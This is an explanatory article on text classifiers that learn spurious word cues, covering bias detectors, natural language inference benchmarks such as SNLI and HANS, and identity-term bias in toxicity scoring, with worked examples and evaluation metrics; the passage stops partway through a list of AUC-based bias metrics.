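# Text classifiers that rely on the wrong words, and how edited inputs reveal it

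## How a classifier learns words instead of the thing it is meant to detect

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are a familiar example. Others sort readers' comments into toxic and acceptable, social media posts into sexist and not sexist, or news sentences into biased and neutral. Developers usually collect texts, have people label them, and use an algorithm to find which features of the writing go with which label, rather than write the rules by hand.

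A well-known weakness of this method is that the algorithm learns to rely on any word that correlates with a label, even if the word has nothing to do with toxicity, sexism or bias. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe a classifier of film reviews that treats the word "Spielberg" as evidence of a good review. Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, but his name is not itself praise. Researchers test whether a classifier depends on such words by editing its inputs, for instance by replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name, and comparing the outputs.

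### Construct, label and cue

The construct is what a classifier's makers want it to detect, as they define it. For a detector of slanted news, it might be lexical bias, the slant that comes from a sentence's choice of words rather than its choice of facts. Nobody can observe lexical bias directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) draw a comparison with social scientists, who have to infer socioeconomic status from things they can observe, such as income, using assumptions that may fail. They argue that much of the harm people attribute to unfair software comes from a mismatch between a construct and the observable stand-in used to measure it.

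In text classification, the label stands in for the construct the classifier is meant to detect. An annotator marks a sentence as biased or neutral, following instructions that may capture the construct well or badly. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the field's term "gold labels" for these human decisions, which evaluators treat as correct by convention.

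A surface cue is a word or simple pattern that a classifier can react to without assessing the construct it is meant to detect. If the construct is lexical bias, "bragged" is a relevant cue when "said" would have been enough, but a politician's name is irrelevant. If the name often appears with the label "biased" in the training data, the link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in that data but does not follow from the construct and can fail on other data.

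### What training rewards

A text classifier is trained on texts paired with labels. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to minimise a loss, which grows as the outputs depart from the labels. The loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so the classifier can learn to rely on any word that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to what the classifier is meant to detect. Wang and Culotta fitted a logistic regression, which gives every word in the vocabulary a single weight, to sentences from film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than "failure".

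Naive Bayes, a still simpler classifier, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It ignores word order and treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. With two classes, its rule is:

odds of bias given the text = [P(biased) / P(neutral)] × the product, over all words w in the text, of [P(w | biased) / P(w | neutral)]

P(biased) is the share of training texts labeled biased, and P(w | biased) is the word's share of all the words in those texts. Each word multiplies the odds that a text is biased by the ratio of its share in biased texts to its share in the other class, so a word equally common in both classes leaves the odds unchanged.

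Take an invented collection of 1,000 news sentences, half of them biased, each 20 words long. A politician named Harlow appears once in each of 100 sentences, and annotators marked 80 of those 100 as biased. Each class contains 10,000 words, so the name's share is 0.008 among biased sentences and 0.002 among neutral ones. The ratio is 4. Now the classifier meets a new sentence, "Harlow arrived in Leeds on Tuesday", whose other words are equally common in both classes. The odds start at 1 to 1, the name makes them 4 to 1, and the probability of bias comes out at 4/5, or 0.8. The classifier flags a travel notice. (Developers usually add one to every count, so that a word missing from one class does not reduce the whole product to zero. The ratio then becomes 81/21, about 3.9, which changes little.)

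Most sentences also contain other evidence, so the name changes the label only when the other words weakly favour neutral. If the other words put the odds of bias at 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, the name raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57, and the classifier flags the sentence. If the other words put the odds at 1 to 10, the name raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.29, and the classifier still labels the sentence neutral.

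Most current detectors are neural networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, language models that developers first train on large amounts of text and then adapt to a task. They read words in context instead of multiplying fixed ratios, so they could in principle learn that a name is immaterial. But as long as the name helps predict the labels, minimizing the loss does not push them to ignore it. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) tested one such detector on names alone. The detector was trained on BABE, a set of news sentences that experts had labelled for biased wording. It classed "Donald Trump" as biased with a confidence of 0.531 and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased with a confidence of 0.809. The odds of bias it assigned to Trump's name were almost five times those it assigned to Clinton's. A bare name is an unusual input, and 0.531 is low confidence. The results show that the names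 affect this detector's output, but not how much they matter within a full sentence.

### Why an ordinary test set does not expose the rule

Developers normally split their labelled texts at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so both parts contain the same correlations. In another 1,000 sentences from the same source, Harlow will again appear in about 100, and the rule "Harlow means biased" will be right for about 80 of them. In a source where the name is equally common in biased and unbiased sentences, the classifier still multiplies the odds of bias by 4 whenever the name appears. If it has only the name to go on, it flags all 100 sentences about Harlow, but only 50 are biased, so its accuracy on them falls to 50%.

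Wang and Culotta deal with this by scoring two groups of test texts separately. The majority group contains the texts where the cue suggests the right label, and the minority group contains those where it suggests the wrong one. The Harlow rule has 100% accuracy on its majority group, the 80 biased sentences, and 0% on its minority group, the 20 neutral ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with an image classifier. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location, and no test on similar images could show which rule it used. When the researchers moved the objects to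 other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location. People expect shape to be the rule because they know what stars and moons are, but the training images did not contain that knowledge.

Collecting more data does not help if it comes from the same source. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models biased data collection as a process of discarding examples. A person draws examples from a balanced pool and, whenever a certain word appears with the disfavoured label, throws the example back with probability r. Among the remaining examples with that word, the favoured label has an expected share of 1/(2 − r), which is one half when nothing is discarded. The Harlow data correspond to r = 0.75, as if someone had thrown back three out of every four neutral sentences about Harlow. Collecting a hundred times as many sentences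 in this way cuts the standard error of the estimate from 0.04 to 0.004 but leaves the expected share at 0.8, so the correlation looks more reliable although the data are just as biased.

A cue such as a name can become correlated with the label even if nobody discards examples on purpose. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish two mechanisms. Under confounding, the cue and the label share a common cause. For example, one newspaper might write about Harlow constantly and also tend to use loaded language. Under selection, the cue and the label together affect which examples enter the collection. For example, the collectors may have noticed sentences about Harlow only when they caused controversy, but collected sentences about everyone else whether or not they did.

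### The scores

Evaluation starts from four counts. With "biased" as the positive class, true positives (TP) are biased sentences the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are biased sentences it misses. False positives (FP) are neutral sentences it flags, and true negatives (TN) are neutral sentences it does not flag. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

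- Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive.
- Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier flags.
- F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two and stays close to the lower one. Researchers often compute it for each class and take the mean, which gives the macro-averaged F1.
- The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of truly negative texts that the classifier wrongly flags.
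- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It runs from −1, where every decision is wrong, through 0, the expected result of coin tossing, to 1, where every decision is right.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer MCC to F1. The F1 of a single class leaves out true negatives and changes if the positive and negative classes are swapped. MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes.

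Here is how a crude rule, "flag a sentence if and only if it mentions Harlow", scores on 1,000 sentences, half of them biased:

| Measure | Same source (80 of 100 Harlow sentences biased) | Balanced source (50 of 100 biased) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| F1 (biased class) | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| MCC | 0.20 | 0.00 |

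Training favours the rule because it beats chance by six points of accuracy on the original source, even though it doesn't assess anyone's wording. The rule wrongly flags all 20 neutral sentences about Harlow and no other neutral sentences, so its false positive rate is 100% for those sentences but only 4% overall. The overall scores don't reveal this, so an evaluator has to suspect the name first and then compute the rate for the sentences that contain it.

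### Two kinds of edit

Editing the inputs gives a more direct check. A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, made to see how the output changes. Here, x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, y is the correct label and f is the classifier's output.

A label-preserving edit, such as changing "Harlow announced the budget" to "Brandt announced the budget", turns a text x into x′ and should not change the correct label, so y(x′) = y(x). The classifier f should then give the same output for both texts, f(x′) = f(x), and an invariance test checks whether it does. Veitch and colleagues write the same condition as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the text as it would read if the property that should not matter, here the politician's identity, had the value z.

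A label-changing edit is a small perturbation that should change the correct label, so y(x′) ≠ y(x). For example, changing "Harlow announced the budget" to "Harlow bragged about the budget" makes a neutral sentence biased. The classifier should then give f(x′) = y(x′), which means f(x′) ≠ f(x) if it was right about the original. A directional test checks that the output, or at least the probability of bias, moves in the expected direction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "sensitivity tests" for edits that make the smallest change needed to flip the true label.

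Neither test is enough alone. A program that labels everything "neutral" passes every invariance test and fails every directional test that goes from neutral to biased. The result also depends on whether the tester compares labels or probabilities. In the earlier sentence where the other words put the odds at 1 to 10, replacing Harlow with a name that carries no weight lowers the probability of "biased" from 0.29 to 0.09. The label is "neutral" both times, so the classifier passes a test that compares only labels, even though it responds to the name.

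What a classifier should do with a cue depends on the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name with the word "not". It defines a cue's probability of necessity as the chance that replacing it with another word would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding it to a text would produce the label. The director's name is low on both, so it should not affect the output. "Not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Removing it may well change the correct label, so it is appropriate for the output to change too. Testing for overreliance on "not" requires texts that all contain the word but have different correct labels. Those texts must also differ in some other word, and Joshi and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail on that word instead.

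Both tests therefore depend on someone having judged the correct label after the edit. In a sentence containing "the convicted fraudster Harlow", for example, replacing Harlow with Brandt may turn a plain fact about one politician into a smear on another. Correlations cannot replace that judgement. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in reviews by people who like pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Predicting this requires knowing what the words mean, and Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of a spurious correlation can do without such knowledge. Wessel and Horych concede that their test sentences remain open to interpretation, even though they chose them so that readers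 would agree on the labels.

Edits are useful because a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that one cannot tell from this number alone whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They used one large language model to edit suspicious patterns out of the texts and a second to check that the correct label still applied. Removing the pattern lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label in 9 of 10 cases for BERT and 6 of 10 for RoBERTa. On film-review sentiment, they found no pattern that the classifier exploited. This method relies on a language model instead of a person to judge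 whether the label still applies, and the language model can also be wrong.

### Bias detectors and biased detectors

A bias detector is a classifier that labels text as biased or prejudiced. A biased detector is one that makes more errors about one party or group of people than another. The invented classifier is both, because it looks for slanted wording but flags bland sentences about Harlow while passing the same sentences about Brandt. Real classifiers have shown similar unevenness when their inputs were edited. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that tested 200 sentiment analysis systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name. Most of the systems assigned lower sentiment to the sentences with common African American names than to those with common European American names.

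The difference matters when researchers use a detector to measure bias. *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026) studied how the news site Nation.Cymru covers political parties. The first stage used a RoBERTa detector that Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, had trained on BABE. In the second stage, a large language model decided whether the slant was aimed at the party in question. The study found biased framing in 15.5% of 7,237 mentions of Reform UK and 7.5% of 8,346 mentions of Plaid Cymru. Parry-Jones checked 50 of the second-stage decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them, but reports no test that swaps the party names in the first stage. If the detector reacts to "Reform UK" as the invented one reacts to Harlow, some of the gap comes from the detector. The second stage can reject mentions that the detector flagged, but it cannot recover slanted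 sentences about Plaid Cymru that the detector missed. The gap may still be entirely real. Swapping the party names and running the detector again would help show whether it is, and would take little computing power, since the first stage ran on a laptop.

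## Sentence-pair benchmarks solved from half of the input

Eisenstein traces much of the interest in spurious correlations in language research to one task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Researchers adopted the task as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing systems, because they expected a model could do well only by understanding both sentences. In 2018, two research groups showed that a program given only the hypothesis could correctly label about two thirds of the pairs in the best-known benchmark.

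### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

That benchmark, SNLI, contains about 550,000 pairs. Its makers used photo captions from Flickr as premises and had online workers write three hypotheses for each: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, uses the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other genres.

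One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. In the neutral one, the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and in the contradiction, she is not taking money for them. All three hypotheses meet the instructions, but they also follow easy recipes. The first makes a detail vaguer, the second adds a purpose, and the third adds "not".

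In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspect that workers used such recipes to write quickly, and they call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. SNLI's guidelines may have encouraged some of them. The example in the guidelines pairs a sentence about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors. In the finished data, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment.

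### Leaving out the premise

To measure how well these patterns predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses and labels alone. A model that gets only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Its score means little unless compared with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 67.0%, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9%, against a majority baseline of 35.4%.

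Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten collections of sentence pairs. Their classifier beat the majority baseline on six, reaching 69.0% on SNLI, and matched it on the other four. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two collections in which people wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label.

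For each word in the hypotheses, Poliak and colleagues computed how often it appeared with each label. In SNLI, all occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 91% of the occurrences of "asleep", 88% of "sleeping" and 84% of "cat". Photo captions usually describe someone doing something, so a worker can contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" is probably on the list because many captions are about dogs, and workers contradicted them by changing the dog to a cat. "Tall" (93%) and "because" (83%) appeared mostly in neutral hypotheses, and "instrument" (90%) in entailed ones. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

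Grammatical errors can be a cue, just as particular words can. In a collection called FN+, software had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, which often produced bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly. They found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

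A partial-input baseline can pick up some real knowledge. On the SPR dataset, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result at the time, 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses resemble "Experts were sentient", and a model can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from the pattern involving sleeping people in SNLI, because it reflects a fact about the world. But if a model can score well using such knowledge alone, the benchmark still doesn't test whether it can draw an inference from a premise.

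Partial-input baselines prove that the data contain clues, but a model that receives both sentences might ignore them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then scored three stronger models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, labelled 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that explanation, but the hard pairs may also be harder in other ways, since a hypothesis that follows no common pattern probably takes more thought to judge. DIIN clearly used the premise too, because it got most of the hard pairs right, whereas fastText by definition got none.

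### Adding words that change nothing

Editing the inputs gives more direct evidence. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read a sample of a leading model's errors on MNLI. They traced 29% to word overlap, where the model answered "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. Another 13% involved words such as "no" and "not". They then wrote programs to generate six stress tests, most by editing MNLI pairs.

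Three of the tests add a statement that is always true to one of the two sentences. This cannot change whether one sentence follows from the other, so the correct label stays the same. Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the first test, "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the second, and "and true is true" five times to every premise in the third. The phrases are odd, but in the first test human annotators' labels still agreed with the original ones 91% of the time.

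The antonym test pairs a sentence with a copy in which one word is replaced by its opposite, which changes the correct label to contradiction. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". The other two tests cover spelling mistakes and simple reasoning about quantities. Naik and colleagues ran six models, three of which appear here. Random guessing would score 33%.

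| Accuracy (%) | Best single model | Best combined model | Simple word-averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited MNLI pairs | 74.2 | 73.7 | 63.5 |
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5 | 52.4 | 43.7 |
| "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.2 | 63.7 | 48.0 |
| Antonyms | 15.1 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Quantities | 21.2 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
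| Spelling mistakes | 51.1 | 68.3 | 60.3 |

The models did far worse than guessing on antonyms. Most of their wrong answers were "entailment", as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap, since the two sentences differ in a single word.

In their negation test, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis to test whether "not" would push models towards answering "contradiction". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but the additional errors were false "neutral" answers, and the number of false contradictions did not rise. Naik and colleagues suggest that the other added words, "false", "is" and "true", lowered accuracy more than "not" did, because they made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. The edit was designed to test negation but also changed the similarity between the sentences, which the accuracy figures alone would not have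 shown.

Training on the edited pairs helped mainly with the phrase used in training. Naik and colleagues expanded the training data of one of the simpler models with a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on unedited pairs. On test pairs with "green is not red" attached instead, it scored 49.0%.

### Pairs that share all their words

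A classifier can easily learn to rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis because overlap usually predicts the right label. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that among the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not.

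McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, around three rules that a model might pick up from such data. The broadest is that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule covers only unbroken runs of words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The narrowest covers only complete grammatical units, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each rule, they generated 10,000 pairs from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

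A BERT model trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time where the rules give the right answer. Where they fail, its accuracy was 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules. It got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models mostly did worse. Scores this far below 50%, the level expected from guessing, mean that the models nearly always gave the answer that the rules predict.

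People also find the sentences difficult. Crowdworkers labeled 76% of the pairs correctly, and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the overlap rules do not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained BERT, it scored 100% on HANS, partly by memorising the templates. In another run, they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis but kept those that don't. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had learned a new crude rule in place of the old one.

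The overlap problem looks much more serious on some test sets than on others. Joshi and colleagues trained BERT and a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, on MNLI and tested them on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high overlap. On the pairs from HANS, BERT scored 12.9% and RoBERTa-large 56.2%. On the pairs from MNLI itself, they scored 82.5% and 93.6%. HANS pairs often depend on the passive voice or on words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so a low score on HANS reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. Both sets of results would make sense if BERT relies on overlap mainly when it cannot handle the grammar.

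### An argument test without the argument

The same weakness appeared in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which looks much harder. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that its neural models did no better than guessing when trained on an expanded version of the data, and took this as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task.

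In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on the task 20 times. Its best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. When they removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two warrants, the best run still scored 71%.

The most useful cue was "not". In 64% of the items, only one warrant contained the word, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. In the test items alone, it was right only 52% of the time, so "not" cannot explain a score of 71%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and think BERT combined many of them.

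To check this, Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the same two warrants. When the claim changes from "Google is not a harmful monopoly" to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the wrong warrant becomes the right one. A model that reads only the warrants must give the same answer to both copies, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50% and a best score of 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right for this version of BERT, trained on 1,210 items, because even a partial understanding of the arguments should have raised its scores noticeably above 50%.

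### Should any single word predict the label?

Until then, researchers had mostly picked out suspicious words by eye or by how strongly they correlated with a label. Gardner and colleagues proposed the general principle that, in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label, because the words around it can always change its effect. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. In such tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader does not judge by that word alone.

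The principle comes with a test. Suppose a word occurs n times, a share p of those occurrences has a certain label, and the share would be p₀ if the word carried no information. Then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

gives the distance between the observed and expected shares in standard errors. For the invented politician Harlow, named in 100 sentences of which 80 are biased, z = (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.3/0.05 = 6. Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some large values by luck, so the threshold has to be strict. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues use a correction that puts it at a z of about 5, which Harlow's name would pass.

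The statistic depends on how often a word occurs as well as how skewed it is. If 8 of 10 sentences about Harlow were biased, z would be only 1.9, while a word with a share of 0.55 in 10,000 sentences would have a z of 10. The test therefore finds common words that a ranking by skew alone would miss. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to".

Models appear to pick up these slight skews. Gardner and colleagues trained a model on SNLI, then tested it on inputs containing a single word. For words with a high z for contradiction, the model's probability of "contradiction" was on average 12.5 points higher than for words with a low z. For entailment, the difference was 14.7 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

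A high z shows that a correlation exists, but not that it is a fault. If "bragged" appeared in 100 sentences, 80 of them biased, its z would also be 6, yet a detector of lexical bias *should* react to "bragged". Gardner and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that using "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to sort film reviews accurately, but that their principle is for testing whether a machine understands language.

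Eisenstein objects that hardly any natural text could meet the condition. He gives the example of a small grammar for restaurant reviews in which each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For the verb and the adjective each to carry no information about the label, reviewers would have to negate exactly half the time, calling a pizza "not disappointing" as often as "delicious". Nobody writes like that, and the resulting imbalance isn't a bias in any ordinary sense. Even in balanced text, changing the adjective would still flip the correct label. Eisenstein would therefore focus on words that correlate with the label even though replacing them would never change the correct label.

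Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words does not achieve its purpose. Suppose the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words moves the problem to groups of three, and balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn. They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping as defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a model should assume this unless the text suggests otherwise.

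Joshi and colleagues' distinction between necessary and sufficient cues gives a more useful answer. Word overlap, like the word "not", matters to the label but doesn't settle it. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the entailment. When they removed the information about overlap from a model's internal representation, accuracy on the affected pairs fell sharply. Removing an irrelevant cue, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, made little difference.

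For a bias detector, this means that a politician's name and a loaded verb need different tests even if their z is the same.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

Benchmark makers responded to these findings, with mixed success. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model, over three rounds. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on the resulting dataset, but a low score from the hypothesis alone is reassuring only if adding the premise raises it. In the second round, a RoBERTa model trained on this data scored 42.6% with the hypothesis alone and 43.3% with both sentences.

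Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not remove the telltale words. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had evidently written hypotheses in many of the same ways as the crowdworkers, but more consistently. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, was checked before release for overlap between the sentences in each pair. A rule that used only this overlap reached an F1 of 57.0% on the unfiltered pairs, 54.1% on the standard version and 39.7% on the hard version.

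BERT still fails on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated that training in 2026, the model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. A training method that rewards the model less for what known cues already predict raised the HANS figure to 54.3% on average, though it varied widely over three runs. BERT dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current language models, so the 9.5% shows the effect of ordinary MNLI training on a small model.

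The evidence is thinner for large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested several on inference pairs involving metaphors. They tended to do worse when the two sentences were longer or shared fewer words, and the study suggests that high overlap may explain their good scores on some metaphorical pairs. This is a correlation across datasets, and pairs with little shared wording may simply be harder. Unlike the work of Naik and colleagues, the study did not edit the overlap while holding the meaning fixed. It also predates the strongest models of 2026, so it cannot establish whether those models still use overlap as a shortcut.

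## Toxicity scores that rise when a comment names a group

When software that moderates online comments relies on shortcuts like those in inference benchmarks, it can silence people. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

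### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

Jigsaw's own researchers were the first to report that early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. The figures for "homosexual" were 0.8% and 0.2%, while "feminist" was equally common in both groups.

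About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' test set were toxic. If the training set had the same proportion, roughly 640 training comments contained "gay" and 370 of those, or 58%, were toxic. In a naive Bayes classifier, the word would multiply the odds of toxicity by about 13. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network, but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

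To measure the effect, they wrote templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", and filled them with terms from a list of 51, including "gay", "Muslim", "deaf" and "Canadian". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes with one term than with another, the term is responsible. For each term t they computed the false positive rate, FPRₜ, and compared it with the rate for all the sentences together:

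false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum is zero if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often whatever the term.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They assumed that published articles are not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. A control model got 4,620 random passages instead.

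The targeted passages reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, so most of the unevenness between terms remained. The random passages raised the difference by 5%. The classifier's general quality hardly changed. Dixon and colleagues measured it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ordinary comments, the AUC was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have noticed neither the fault nor the improvement.

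The harm from such a fault depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people will struggle to discuss anything using the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word will appear sooner than others.

### Measuring one group against the rest

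The false positive equality difference depends on the threshold, but many websites rank comments by score without setting one. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed three versions of the AUC that need no threshold. Each compares comments that mention a given group (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background).

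An invented example with eight comments shows how they work:

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.9 |

- The subgroup AUC uses only the comments that mention the group. Both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones, so it is 1.
- The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. Of the four possible pairs, one is in the wrong order, because the harmless comment at 0.7 outscores the toxic one at 0.6. The result is 3/4, or 0.75.
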